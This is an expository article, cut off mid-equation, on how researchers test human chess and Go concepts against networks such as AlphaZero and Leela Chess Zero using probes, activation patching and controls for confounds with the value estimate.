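# Human chess and Go expertise as a source of hypotheses about game-playing networks

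## What human experts know about chess and Go, and how a network can be tested against it

Chess and Go are two-player board games without chance or hidden information. People have written about both for centuries, and programs built around neural networks now play both better than any person. A neural network is a calculation with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training tunes until the results are good. Nobody decides in advance what the parameters should mean, and reading them one by one doesn't show how the network chooses a move. Researchers have therefore turned to what human players know. They take an idea that experts use to understand the game, guess that some part of the network serves the same function, and test the guess by measuring or altering what the network computes.

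### Concepts and procedures

Much of what experts know is names for properties of a position. Chess players call a pawn "passed" when no opposing pawn can stop it from advancing to the last rank, where it becomes a queen or another piece. King safety is a looser idea. It depends on how many and which enemy pieces attack the squares around the king, and on the pawns that shelter the king.

Go players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a connected group, removing it from the board, by occupying the last empty point next to it. A group is alive when the opponent cannot capture it, usually because it encloses two separate empty points that the opponent can never fill at the same time. A ladder is a sequence in which the attacker leaves the defender's group only one escape point at each turn. The group extends diagonally across the board until it reaches the edge and is captured,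 or reaches a friendly stone and escapes.

Experts also know how to think ahead, which is a procedure rather than a property of the board. "If I go there, he takes, then I mate" is a calculation of three moves, counting each player's turn as one move. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) uses a puzzle of this kind, in which White puts a knight on g6, Black has nothing better than to take it with a pawn, and White's rook moves to h4 with checkmate. Go players call this reading, and they need it to judge a ladder. The shape is easy to recognise, but whether the chase succeeds depends on what is at the far end of the board, dozens of moves away.

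Researchers have to search a network differently for concepts and for procedures. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) defines a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. The number can be 1 or 0, for whether a player has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, or a graded score, for the mobility of the pieces. Researchers can look for where the network holds that number. A procedure also has intermediate results, such as the rook's arrival on h4. To show that a network follows a procedure, researchers have to find those results in the network and show that its final choice depends on them.

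### Recognition and calculation in human players

Psychologists debated the two kinds of knowledge long before anyone could test a network for them. De Groot (1978), in *Thought and Choice in Chess*, describes sessions held between 1938 and 1943 in which players up to world-champion level looked at an unfamiliar position from a real game and thought aloud until they chose a move. In one position, de Groot compared five grandmasters with five expert-class players, who rank below masters. The grandmasters' deepest lines averaged 6.8 moves, and the experts' averaged 6.6. Four of the five grandmasters found a move that would almost certainly have won, but none of the experts did. De Groot concluded that a master grasps what a position is about almost at once and so calculates the right lines, though not noticeably longer ones.

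If that is correct, the difference should show within seconds. De Groot had four players look at positions for 2 to 15 seconds and then reconstruct them. The grandmaster Max Euwe and de Groot, a player of about master strength, each scored 93%, an expert 68% and a weaker club player 51%. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) repeated the test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner, who saw each board for five seconds. In positions from real middle games, with 24 to 26 pieces, the master put about 16 pieces on the right squares, the amateur eight and the beginner four. To rule out generally better memory as the explanation, they also shuffled the pieces at random, and the master's advantage disappeared. They inferred that a master remembers familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks, while a beginner remembers single pieces.

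These samples are tiny, and later work has qualified the findings. Strong players turn out to keep a small advantage even on random boards. The claim that masters calculate no deeper than weaker players needs more revision. Gobet (1998), in *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, gave de Groot's position to 48 Swiss players and again found no reliable difference in the deepest line, but the average depth rose with skill, from 2.9 moves in the weakest group to 5.0 among masters. The masters also considered fewer first moves than the stronger of the two amateur groups (3.2 against 6.5), as de Groot's account would suggest. Campitelli and Gobet then used more complex positions and found a strong effect of skill on depth, with strong masters sometimes reaching ten times the figures of earlier studies. So masters both recognize and calculate, and how much they calculate depends on the position. A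 test of whether a human or a network calculates therefore needs positions where recognition is not enough.

### AlphaZero, Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish

Most of the research concerns two programs. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, presented AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. At its centre is a network that they write as

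(**p**, v) = f_θ(s).

Here s is the position, θ stands for the parameters, **p** is a list of probabilities, one for every move, and v is an estimate of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The part that produces **p** is called the policy network, and the part that produces v is called the value network. They share most of their computation and separate only near the end.

A separate program, Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), uses the network to explore possible continuations and choose a move. In each simulation, the program follows one path down a tree of moves from the current position. At every step it favors moves that it has seldom tried, that have a high probability under the policy, and that have led to good values so far. At the end of the path, it updates its averages with the network's value for the position it has reached. After many simulations (800 per move during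 training), it picks a move based on how often it visited each one.

Training begins with random parameters and hence random play. After each game the procedure adjusts the parameters to reduce

l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²,

where z is the actual result and **π** lists the search's preferences among the moves. The squared term pulls the value towards the result. The term with the logarithm pulls the policy towards the search, and the last one keeps the parameters small. A consequence matters for everything that follows: the policy network learns to guess, in a single pass, what hundreds of simulations would have concluded. Perhaps it does so by recognition alone. But the training gives it a reason to do some calculating of its own, if its layers can manage it.

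The chess version played 44 million games against itself in nine hours, on thousands of specialised chips. In a 100-game match against Stockfish 8, a leading conventional program, it won 28 games and drew 72. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. Silver and colleagues supplied the rules, an input and output format shaped like the board, and a few settings such as the typical number of legal moves, but no human games.

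Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is AlphaZero's open-source successor, so outsiders can download and inspect it. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*, the project follows AlphaZero's methods but spreads the training over many computers. AlphaZero's network is convolutional, so each layer combines information from neighbouring squares. In 2022 Leela's developers switched to transformers, the kind of network behind large language models. A transformer works on a sequence of items, and units called attention heads move information between them. Leela's transformer uses the 64 squares of the board as its items, in place of the pieces of text in a language model.

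The change to transformers made the networks stronger. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) reports that one transformer's policy, without any search, is 270 Elo points stronger than that of the project's best convolutional network. On the Elo scale, the usual rating system for chess, a lead of that size means winning about 83% of the available points. *Chessformer*, a newer design that also treats squares as items, added more than 100 further points to the engine. The network that Jenner and colleagues examined has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and its rating on the website Lichess is above 2600 with search switched off. It is convenient to study because, without search, any calculation it performs must happen inside the network.

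Stockfish 8 works on the opposite principle. People wrote its evaluation by hand, and it has the form

v(s, w) = φ(s)ᵀw.

Each entry of φ(s) measures one feature of the position, and the matching entry of w sets how much that feature counts. The program multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the products. The features include material, mobility, pawn structure, king safety, threats and passed pawns. The sum is reliable only in quiet positions, where no captures or checks are pending, so Stockfish combines it with a very large search.

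Stockfish 8, though long outdated as a player, is very useful as a source of definitions for chess concepts. Its programmers had to turn vague chess terms into exact functions, which a computer can apply to a hundred thousand positions without asking a grandmaster. McGrath and colleagues took their main list of concepts from it and added others of their own. The definitions are simplifications. Stockfish's king safety, for example, is a score that a program can compute quickly, and a grandmaster may well judge the same king differently. Go has no comparable set of definitions, so hypotheses about Go networks have to come from the players' own terms. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), nobody managed to write successful rules of thumb for evaluating a Go position, and programs had to learn them from games.

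### What researchers do inside the network

The puzzle position with the knight on g6 enters the network as a block of numbers, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones. The numbers a layer produces for a position are called the layer's activations. AlphaZero has 20 main layers with 16,384 activations each, or 256 for every square. Leela also has a list of activations for each square at each layer, so we can talk about "the activations on h4 after layer 10".

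The simplest tool is a probe, a small model that researchers train to predict something from the activations. In its linear form it computes

g(**z**) = **w**ᵀ**z** + b,

where **z** holds the activations and training chooses the weights **w** and the constant b. For a yes-or-no concept the result passes through a function that squeezes it between 0 and 1. A probe could learn to predict from many positions whether White has a passed pawn, or where White's next piece but one will land. In the puzzle the right answer to the latter is h4.

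A successful probe is only limited evidence that a network uses a concept. Everything about a position already follows from the board, so the network cannot add information, but it can make information easier to read. McGrath and colleagues therefore compare each probe with one trained on the raw input. They also point out that probing finds correlation, not causation, so a network may represent a quantity that plays no part in its choice of move.

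Finding out which activations cause a network's output requires changing them. Activation patching does this with two positions that differ in a small but decisive way. Jenner and colleagues use two that differ only on the square h6, which changes Leela's output drastically. They run the network on both positions and store the activations. Then they run it on the original puzzle again, but at one layer they replace the activations on a single square, say h4, with those from the altered position, and let the computation continue. If the knight move now receives a much lower probability, the original activations on h4 contained something the network needed.

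Ablation is a cruder method in which the researcher sets part of the computation to zero, such as the connection that lets one attention head pass information from h4 to g6, and observes the output. Steering adds a chosen direction to the network's activations. Suppose that the activations on a square where a rook is about to give mate differ from ordinary ones in a consistent direction. A researcher could add that direction on h4 in a position where no mate exists and check whether the knight sacrifice becomes more probable. Both methods can push the network into a state that never arises in normal play, in which case a changed move may only mean that the intervention disrupted the network. Patching is less prone to this problem because the activations it inserts come from a real run, although the mixture of two runs is also artificial.

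A fall in a move's probability from 99% to 94% divides its odds by about 6.5, and so does a fall from 50% to 13%, though the first looks much smaller in percentage points. The look-ahead studies therefore measure changes in log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p. Jenner and colleagues measured an average fall of 1.88 in log odds when they patched one particular square. A move that starts at 50% has log odds of 0, so a fall of that size takes its odds to e^(−1.88), or about 0.15 to 1, which is a probability of 0.15/1.15, or 13%.

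### A human idea as a causal hypothesis

These tools make it possible to test an expert's idea against the network. A player explains the puzzle by saying that the knight goes to g6 because the rook will then mate on h4. Applied to the network, this explanation becomes the hypothesis that its output (the knight move) depends on an intermediate result (the rook's mate on h4). To test this, the researcher proposes where the network stores that result. Jenner and colleagues guessed that Leela represents a future move on the squares that the move involves, since the last step of its policy computes each legal move's score from just those squares. If so, disturbing h4 should substantially reduce the probability of the knight move, while disturbing a square unrelated to the line should reduce it only slightly.

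The comparison between squares is the most important evidence, because damaging almost any network makes it worse. It also helps test the main alternative explanation, that the network has only learned many rules of thumb about what good moves look like. A rule such as "sacrifice the knight when the king is hemmed in" gives no particular reason for the rook's landing square to matter more than its neighbours. But a rule of thumb may happen to involve h4, so one puzzle cannot decide between the explanations.

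The same test applies to concepts. If a direction in the activations represents a passed pawn, adding it should change the value estimate roughly as a passed pawn would. If a probe detects the concept but the intervention doesn't change the output, the sensible conclusion is that the information is present but nobody has yet shown that the network uses it.

Human experts mostly give researchers a place to start. AlphaZero's main layers produce more than 300,000 activations for every position, and a researcher has little to go on without some idea of what to look for. But McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that researchers who rely on a list of human concepts can miss whatever is not on it, and that the list can bias their picture of the network towards the concepts it includes.

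Games are unusually well suited to this kind of work. Their rules are exact, so a researcher can move one piece and know precisely what has changed. Researchers can often check the best move too, because a forced mate can be proved and tables give perfect play for every chess position with up to six pieces and for some with seven. Elsewhere, they have to rely on the move a strong engine chooses, which is weaker evidence but still far better than anything available for something like an essay. Centuries of theory supply the hypotheses, and chess programmers have already written many of them as code.

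McGrath and colleagues give one more reason, which I find the most persuasive.

Earlier studies had found human-like concepts in networks trained on human text or on pictures that people had labelled, but those networks may have absorbed the concepts from their data. AlphaZero was trained without any human games. If something like king safety is found in it, the network cannot have copied the idea from people, and the most likely source is the game itself. However, McGrath and colleagues took their test positions from an archive of human games, so their results apply to the kinds of position that people reach.

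## Testing AlphaZero for human chess concepts

McGrath and colleagues wanted to find out whether AlphaZero had learned human chess concepts without human games. They trained it again from random parameters for a million steps, each using 4,096 positions from recent self-play, and saved copies during training so that they could look for a concept in early versions of the network as well as the final one. They released a preprint in 2021 and published a revised version in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. One of the co-authors is Vladimir Kramnik, world chess champion from 2000 to 2007. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, counts the study among the first in "chess interpretability".

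The study concerns only the network. In it, "AlphaZero prefers a move" means that the policy network gives the move a high probability before any search.

### The concepts and the positions

Stockfish 8 supplied the broad concepts. Besides terms such as mobility and king safety, its evaluation has scores for space and for each type of piece, and one called imbalance, which corrects the material count for particular combinations of pieces. The team also used the total score as a concept. Stockfish computes most of these for White and for Black, and the team mainly used the difference:

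c_threats(total) = c_threats(White) − c_threats(Black).

The team chose Stockfish 8, an old version, because Sadler and Regan's book *Game Changer* (2019) had already compared AlphaZero's style with that version's, and they wanted to be able to refer to the book's observations.

They added 116 concepts of their own to these terms, most of them narrower. Some indicate whether the player to move is in check or can capture the opponent's queen. Others detect forks, in which one piece attacks two at once, or pins, in which a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable one behind it. Many describe how the pawns are arranged.

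The team took positions from 100,000 games drawn at random from ChessBase's commercial archive of human games. They computed every concept for every position and removed duplicates. For a graded concept such as mobility, they trained the probe on 100,000 positions, tuned it on another 30,000 and tested it on 30,000 more. For a yes-or-no concept such as whether a player is in check, they balanced the yes and no examples, because nobody is in check in most positions and a probe that always output "no" would look accurate. Balancing left fewer positions for rare concepts, but always at least 50,363 for training.

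"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" used positions from human games at every stage of training, although AlphaZero's own games were available. AlphaZero plays differently after 200,000 training steps than after 20,000, so its games contain different positions. Because the set of human positions was fixed, any change in a probe's score had to come from the network.

### The probe and its controls

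For each concept, layer and saved copy of the network, the team trained a separate linear probe. With 16,384 weights to choose and at most 100,000 examples, a probe could easily fit accidents of the data. They therefore chose the weights **w** and the constant b to minimise

(1/N) Σₙ (**w**ᵀ**z**ₙ + b − cₙ)² + λ(‖**w**‖₁ + |b|),

where **z**ₙ holds the activations for position n and cₙ is the true value of the concept there. The first term is the average squared error. The second is an L1 penalty: ‖**w**‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and λ sets how much that sum counts. A penalty of this form drives most weights to exactly zero, so the probe ends up reading a small part of the layer. Such a probe is called sparse. The team picked λ separately for each probe from two or three values, whichever did best on the tuning positions.

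They scored graded concepts on the test positions with the coefficient of determination,

r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²,

where g is the probe's prediction and c̄ is the average value of the concept. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. At an r² of 0.75 the squared error is a quarter of what guessing the average would give, so the typical error is half as large. For yes-or-no concepts they rescaled the share of correct answers so that guessing scores 0. A probe that is right 90% of the time scores 0.8.

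A high score might come from the probe or the data and have little to do with AlphaZero's training. The team therefore trained probes to predict random numbers, in addition to comparing the scores with those of probes on the raw input. The random-number probes scored zero everywhere, so the probes weren't just memorising positions. The published version also compares the scores with those from the untrained network, because even random layers turn the board into a much longer list of numbers, and a linear probe can sometimes predict a concept more accurately from a longer list.

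Since no layer can add information about a position, a rise in r² from one layer to the next means the network has done some of the computation for the concept.

The team plotted the scores for each concept against depth in the network and training steps. They call these what-when-where plots because each one shows what the network represents, when in training it began to do so, and at which layers.

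### Concepts that appear, and concepts that fade

The most ambitious target was Stockfish's total score, a sum of many hand-tuned terms. Probes predicted it poorly early in training, but their accuracy began to climb after 16,000 steps. From 64,000 steps, r² was above 0.75 after ten layers, and accuracy levelled off at about 128,000 steps. Some agreement is expected, because AlphaZero's value network also has to estimate who stands better. The narrower concepts are therefore better evidence, and many of them followed a similar course, with low accuracy until about 32,000 steps and a rapid rise afterwards.

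In the trained network, accuracy typically rose over the first ten layers and then stayed level. Checks, threats and the chance to capture a queen gradually became easier to detect, as one would expect if the early layers work out what the pieces can do. A second training run from a different random start gave similar plots. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on AlphaZero because its parameters are not public. However, Hammersborg and Strümke (2024), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, applied the method to Leela networks of the same design and obtained similar results.

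In well-trained networks, the scores for threats, material and imbalance peaked at an early layer and dropped sharply in later ones. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network uses these quantities as intermediate steps, then either discards them or stores them in a form that a linear probe cannot read. A researcher who examined only the last layer, as is common, would have missed them.

Stockfish's imbalance score also became harder to predict from the later layers after about 100,000 training steps, although AlphaZero was still improving. Sadler and Regan had concluded from AlphaZero's games that it values unequal trades of pieces differently from Stockfish, and the probes found a matching difference inside the network. This shows that a human definition can help even where it fails, because researchers needed Stockfish's definition to measure how the network moved towards it and then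 away from it.

Piece counts show how easy these plots are to misread. A probe could predict each player's piece count from every layer, including the raw input, even before training. Yet the difference between the two counts became predictable only after training, and more so in deeper layers. An unrestricted linear probe could have subtracted one count from the other at any layer, but the sparsity penalty let this probe use too little of its input to do so. The rise in accuracy here means that the network came to store the difference in a few activations, where a sparse probe could find it, not that the network only then learned which player has more pieces.

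The probes did worst on concepts about pawns. One of these concepts counts the pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop, which matters to players because such pawns get in the bishop's way. Even the best probes predicted it poorly, and a few concepts scored close to zero at every layer and every stage of training. There are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces, so a probe has to use more activations to keep track of them, and the penalty discourages this. The low scores therefore don't show that AlphaZero ignores pawn structure.

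### Mate threats and the twelve queens

One concept the team devised was whether the opponent could give checkmate in one move if allowed to. Every chess player learns to check for this before moving. Probes predicted it well, and their accuracy kept rising through the whole depth of the network, which was not true of most concepts. The preprint concludes that training had produced "at least a single-move lookahead" inside the network. The published version says more cautiously that some one-step planning is "arguably encoded".

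The careful wording fits the evidence better. Whether a mate threat exists is a fact about the current position, even though its definition involves a future move. A strong player often recognises a mating pattern at a glance, and a network might do the same without representing the mating move itself. The probe also does not show whether the network's choice of move depends on the threat. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), a study of AlphaZero in the board game Hex, combined probes with behavioural tests to connect what the network represents with how it plays.

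McGrath and colleagues found further evidence of look-ahead in the mistakes of their probe for Stockfish's total score. The probe was most accurate at layer 10 of the fully trained network, so they examined the 0.05% of test positions with the largest squared errors at that layer, about 15 of 30,000. In 12 of these, the probe's score was more favourable to White than Stockfish's, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange.

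When Black's queen has just taken White's and White is about to recapture, White is a queen behind, and Stockfish's evaluation function scores the position accordingly. This doesn't hurt Stockfish's play, because it searches until the captures are over before relying on the evaluation. AlphaZero's search has no such rule and may use the network to evaluate a position in the middle of the exchange, so the network has to account for the recapture itself. If it does, its activations will represent the position as roughly level, and so will a probe that reads them, unlike Stockfish's evaluation function.

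The team made clever use of the probe's errors. They had trained it to reproduce Stockfish's score, and it failed in positions where a chess player would call that score misleading. But the penalty used in training could explain at least part of this pattern, because a penalised probe tends to predict values closer to the average than the true ones. Its largest errors will therefore be on the most extreme scores. In games between competent players, who often resign when they lose a queen for nothing, such scores are likely to occur in the middle of a queen exchange. To separate the two explanations, one could compare these 12 positions with others in which White is just as far behind but cannot recapture. The team offer their interpretation as a hypothesis.

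### Opening play and human history

The openings players choose reflect what they think matters in chess, and the record of human openings goes back more than five centuries. AlphaZero's training produces a comparable record for a player that starts with only the rules. McGrath and colleagues compared the two records.

"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" measured the variety of first moves by their entropy in bits, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of each move. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally likely moves with the same variety. White has 20 possible first moves, and the untrained network gave them all about the same probability, for an entropy of 4.32 bits. After a million training steps, the average over several training runs was 2.86 bits, equivalent to about seven equally likely moves. Human players' first moves instead became more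 varied over time. In games from 1400 to 1800, nearly everyone began by advancing the king's pawn two squares (e4), and the entropy was only 0.33 bits. By the end of the twentieth century, it had reached 1.87 bits among top players, equivalent to between three and four equally likely moves.

AlphaZero narrowed its choices over training, while people widened theirs over time. The team point out that the two records are not fully comparable, because the human one consists mostly of games by fairly expert players, whereas AlphaZero's includes its time as a beginner. If the human record included the games of every novice since 1400, its curve might start higher. The team also warn against making much of AlphaZero's late preference for the queen's pawn move d4, because it trains on quick games with added randomness.

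The network's move preferences narrowed abruptly. They stayed nearly uniform for about 25,000 steps, and then the network adopted e4 as a sensible first move within about 10,000 steps, or 1% of the training. Black's four classical replies to e4 together had 20% of the probability at the start, as expected for 4 moves out of 20, and 80% by 60,000 steps. The network favoured some moves only briefly. After both sides had advanced their king's pawns, it quickly adopted d4 as White's next move and dropped it almost as quickly for the knight move that most people play.

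Many concepts became readable in the same period, and the team suggests that the network needed concepts of material and mobility before it could tell good openings from bad ones. This order is plausible, but the timing is weak evidence for it. A rapidly improving network gets better at many things at once, so the same curves would appear if neither development depended on the other.

The most surprising result concerns the Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest openings still in use, in which White's bishop attacks a knight on the third move. Black's traditional reply is the pawn move a6. The alternative, a knight move known as the Berlin defence, was long considered slightly worse. Doggers writes in *How AlphaZero Learns Chess* that it became popular at the top level only after Kramnik used it successfully in his 2000 title match against Garry Kasparov. Many experts now consider the two replies equally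 good.

The team trained AlphaZero four times and compared the results. Two of the networks gave the Berlin defence probabilities of 92.8% and 88.9%, and the other two gave a6 89.2% and 85.8%. Each network began giving most of its probability to one reply early in training and continued to do so, rather than dividing it between the two as might be expected if the replies are equally good. Which reply a network favoured seems to have depended on chance.

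The result complicates one hope behind the comparison, that chess theory has a natural course which people would follow again if history restarted. Nenad Tomašev, one of the co-authors, told Doggers that he wondered about this, and he calls AlphaZero, which can be restarted, a "Petri dish" for the question. Four runs developed two different preferences in the Ruy Lopez. A researcher with only one network might have mistaken its preference for a discovery about chess. Findings about concepts call for the same caution, so it is reassuring that the team repeated the probes on a second run.

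### Kramnik's assessment

The team saved AlphaZero after 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 training steps and had each version play 100 games against the next. Before seeing any of the other results, Kramnik studied sample games and described what the stronger version in each pair had learned.

The version at 32,000 steps won all 100 of its games against the one at 16,000. Kramnik thought the earlier version lost because it had only a crude idea of what pieces are worth and misjudged them in complicated positions, so it entered exchanges that lost material. The version at 64,000 steps then beat the one at 32,000 by 79 wins to 1, with 20 draws. Kramnik saw the main difference in king safety. The weaker version underestimated its opponent's attacks, including those that began with a long-term sacrifice, and overestimated its own. At 128,000 steps, in his view, AlphaZero judged much better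 which attacks would succeed, and it would sometimes accept a sacrifice, defend, and win with the extra material. He saw less difference in quiet positional play and in endgames. The published result of the match between the 128,000-step and 64,000-step versions, 52 wins, 20 draws and 8 losses, adds up to only 80 games.

His account agrees with the measurements on the main point, that AlphaZero learned about material before king safety. The team also modelled AlphaZero's value estimates as a combination of Stockfish's terms, and material gained weight before king safety in that model too. Since he hadn't seen those results, the agreement is some evidence, though it is hard to say how much. Many human beginners improve in the same order, so an experienced player might expect it in any learner. There was also only one judge.

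Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero learned tactics before positional play, and the team tried to test this. They generated games from two sets of openings, one that usually leads to sharp fights, such as the Najdorf and the King's Indian, and one that leads to slower play, such as the Berlin and the Queen's Gambit Declined. Doggers reports that the games gave circumstantial support and that the team want further work on the order in which skills appear. The test shows how an expert can contribute to such a study. The probes had no concept called "tactics", so a player had to suggest the distinction, and testing it required knowing what kind of play each opening leads to.

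### Looking without a list of concepts

Every probe begins with a concept that somebody has already defined. To look for others, McGrath and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation, which needs no labels. One can put a layer's activations into a large table **A**, with a row for every square of every position and 256 columns, and approximate it by a product of two smaller tables:

**A** ≈ **ΩF**.

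Each row of **F** is a pattern of activations, called a factor, and **Ω** records how strongly each factor is present on each square. The team used 36 factors per layer. Neither table can contain negative entries, so the method has to build up the activations by adding patterns, which tends to produce separate, recognisable parts. A researcher can then colour the 64 squares of any position by the strength of one factor and try to work out what it means.

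Some of the pictures were immediately clear. One factor might highlight the squares that the opponent's pieces threaten, and another might highlight good candidate moves for the player. Factors of this kind in the early layers fit the probes' evidence that the network computes possible moves there. Other pictures took more thought. Thomas McGrath called the work "an interesting puzzle" and told ChessBase that there were "loads of factors we don't understand yet".

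Most of the factors in the later layers belong to that group. The probes show the same gap, since their scores generally stop rising after about ten of the network's 20 layers. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the second half of the network is either choosing moves or computing something that isn't on their list. They can't tell which, but they have a rough idea of where to look for concepts that people lack. Kramnik told Doggers that AlphaZero seems to find meaning in patterns that make little sense to people, and that human players may be missing something important.

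An unexplained factor is not necessarily a new concept, because it may mix several ideas or be only part of one. The researchers chose to use 36 factors, and a different number would have divided the activations differently. When a factor looks familiar, its label depends on a person's impression of some coloured boards, which is a weaker test than a probe's score on 30,000 positions that were not used to train it.

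### What a probe score can settle

Sparsity made the probes manageable, but McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that a sparse probe will miss most of a concept that the network spreads thinly over thousands of activations. Threats may be an example. Stockfish's overall threat score was fairly hard to predict, while two specific threats, capturing the queen and mate, were easy. AlphaZero may represent threats in many separate parts, or it may weigh them differently from Stockfish. Loosening the sparsity penalty would help in the first case, but the probe could then compute more of the concept itself, so a high score would be weaker evidence about AlphaZero.

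"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" also raises the concern that some of the concepts are subjective. If a probe poorly predicts Stockfish's king safety score, AlphaZero may have no concept of king safety, or it may have a better one than Stockfish's, and the probe's accuracy can't distinguish between the two.

Finally, nobody has established how high a probe's score must be to show that a network represents a concept. An r² of 0.75 sounds impressive for Stockfish's total score but would be poor for a simple count of pawns, which a probe can read off the board. In drawing its conclusion about human concepts, the team explicitly assumes that a layer represents whatever a linear probe can predict from it. Comparing probe results across layers and stages of training doesn't require a threshold. If a sparse probe fails on the raw input and on the untrained network but succeeds at layer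 10 after 64,000 steps, training has made the concept easier to read. This pattern holds for a large part of the list of concepts.

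## Telling a chess concept apart from who is winning

The features of a position that chess players have named are mostly ones that help to win games. Stockfish adds up its scores for these features to estimate who is winning, and AlphaZero's value network learns to estimate the same thing. A probe that predicts Stockfish's threat score from AlphaZero's activations may therefore have found either a representation of threats or only the network's estimate of who is winning. That estimate would predict the threat score fairly well, because the player with more threats is usually doing better. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that a successful probe may have picked up a confounder (a variable that produces this kind of misleading agreement) instead of the concept.

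### How well value alone can predict a concept

If the threat score had a correlation of 0.7 with the network's value estimate, a probe that used only the value estimate would score r² = 0.7² = 0.49, even if the network did not represent threats at all. The 0.7 is invented for illustration, and the true correlation would differ from concept to concept.

The same thing happens with yes-or-no concepts. Suppose the concept is whether the threat score is above its median, and the probe answers yes whenever the value estimate is above its own median. If both quantities follow a normal distribution, the probability of a correct answer is

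1/2 + arcsin(0.7)/π ≈ 0.5 + 0.247 = 0.747,

or about 75%. On the rescaled measure, where guessing scores 0, that is again 0.49.

If a concept has a correlation of 0.5 with the value estimate, value alone gives an r² of 0.25 and 67% correct answers. At a correlation of 0.9, these rise to 0.81 and 86%. To match the r² of 0.75 that probes achieved for Stockfish's total score, the correlation would need to be about 0.87. This is quite possible for the total score, which is itself an estimate of who is winning, but hard to believe for a concept such as whether a pawn is pinned. The confound is probably worst for the broad Stockfish terms. The team increased it by taking White's score minus Black's, because that difference favours one side, as the value estimate does.

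The main probe results are some evidence against the simplest version of this objection. The scores for threats and material peaked at an early layer and then fell. The value network takes its input from the last shared layer, so that layer must still contain the information it uses to estimate the result. A probe that relied on value alone should have done well there, but these did badly. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the value network processes its input further before producing an estimate, and a sparse linear probe might not be able to read value from the last shared layer either. Training a probe to predict the value estimate at every layer, and comparing its curve with the curve for threats, would help settle this.

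### Predicting AlphaZero's value from human concepts

McGrath and colleagues also examined the relation between concepts and value from the other end. They used the concept scores of a position to predict the network's value estimate v, with the model

v̂ = tanh(**w**ᵀ**c** + b).

Here **c** lists the concept scores, **w** lists their weights, and tanh maps the result to between −1 and 1. The team fitted the weights on 100,000 positions by minimising the average absolute difference between v̂ and v, tested them on 30,000 more, and repeated this for successive versions of the network. They avoided squared errors because these systematically underweighted the pieces.

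In one version of the model, **c** contained only the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After 128,000 training steps, the weights were close to the standard piece values, in which a rook is worth about five pawns and a queen about nine. In another version, **c** contained six broad Stockfish terms, and each was divided by its standard deviation to make the weights comparable. Material began to affect the result at 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility at 32,000 and later. Space began to have an effect late, and the effect was small. Imbalance received a negative weight close to zero, which fits the finding that probes predicted it poorly from the later layers.

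The regression weights do not show that AlphaZero learned to use material first and king safety afterwards, because the scores in **c** come from the board and the regression does not use the network's activations. Any accurate evaluation of chess positions would give broadly similar weights, however it was produced. For example, an endgame table is only a list of the results of perfect play for every position with a few pieces, but a regression of those results on material would still give material a large weight, because the player with more pieces usually wins.

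The regression's terms are also correlated. A player who is attacking tends to have mobile pieces, several threats and an opponent with an unsafe king. If AlphaZero's estimate depended on mobility but not on king safety, and Stockfish's mobility score were an imperfect measure of what the network computes, the regression would still give king safety some weight. *Correlated Confounding Variables Are Not Easily Controlled for in Large Survey Research* (2025) illustrates the general problem with an imaginary population whose features are all correlated although none influences another. Regression still gives these features weight, which an investigator can easily mistake for influence. McGrath and colleagues call their weights a surrogate for AlphaZero's "style", which is fair because the weights summarise which positions the network rates highly but don't show how it arrives at those ratings.

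### Controls for the probe

The team's comparisons with the raw input and the untrained network don't remove the confound between the concept and who is winning. Like the concept, the value estimate is hard to read from the raw board, and an untrained network doesn't produce a useful one. Both comparisons would therefore come out the same way if the probe read only value.

Testing a probe on random labels also can't show whether it detects a chess concept or just who is winning. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a control task with arbitrary labels, which a probe can predict only by memorizing them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If selectivity is low, the probe has probably learned the real task itself rather than found the answer in the network's activations. But a probe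 for threats that only detects who is winning would still have high selectivity, because it would predict threats reasonably well and random labels no better than chance.

A more direct remedy is to match positions on value. A researcher could keep only positions that the network evaluates as about equal, divide them into those where White has many threats and those where White has few, and test whether a probe can still distinguish the two groups. *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* deals with a similar problem in brain research, where the confounders were participants' sex and recruitment site. It compares regressing out the confounders with balancing the groups, either by dropping participants or by counting some more than once. After each correction, it also checks whether the confounder still predicts the label. A chess study should likewise check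 whether value still predicts the number of threats.

Matching positions on value creates a new problem in chess, because value is roughly a sum of advantages. If White has many threats but the position is equal, White is probably worse off in some other way, perhaps a pawn down. The probe could then detect threats indirectly, by detecting missing pawns. If value were exactly the sum of six independent, normally distributed terms with equal variance, holding value fixed would give every pair of terms a correlation of −0.2. Matching on material and other terms as well would reduce this problem but leave few positions.

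Researchers can also regress value out of the activations. For each activation zᵢ, they fit

zᵢ = βᵢv + aᵢ + εᵢ

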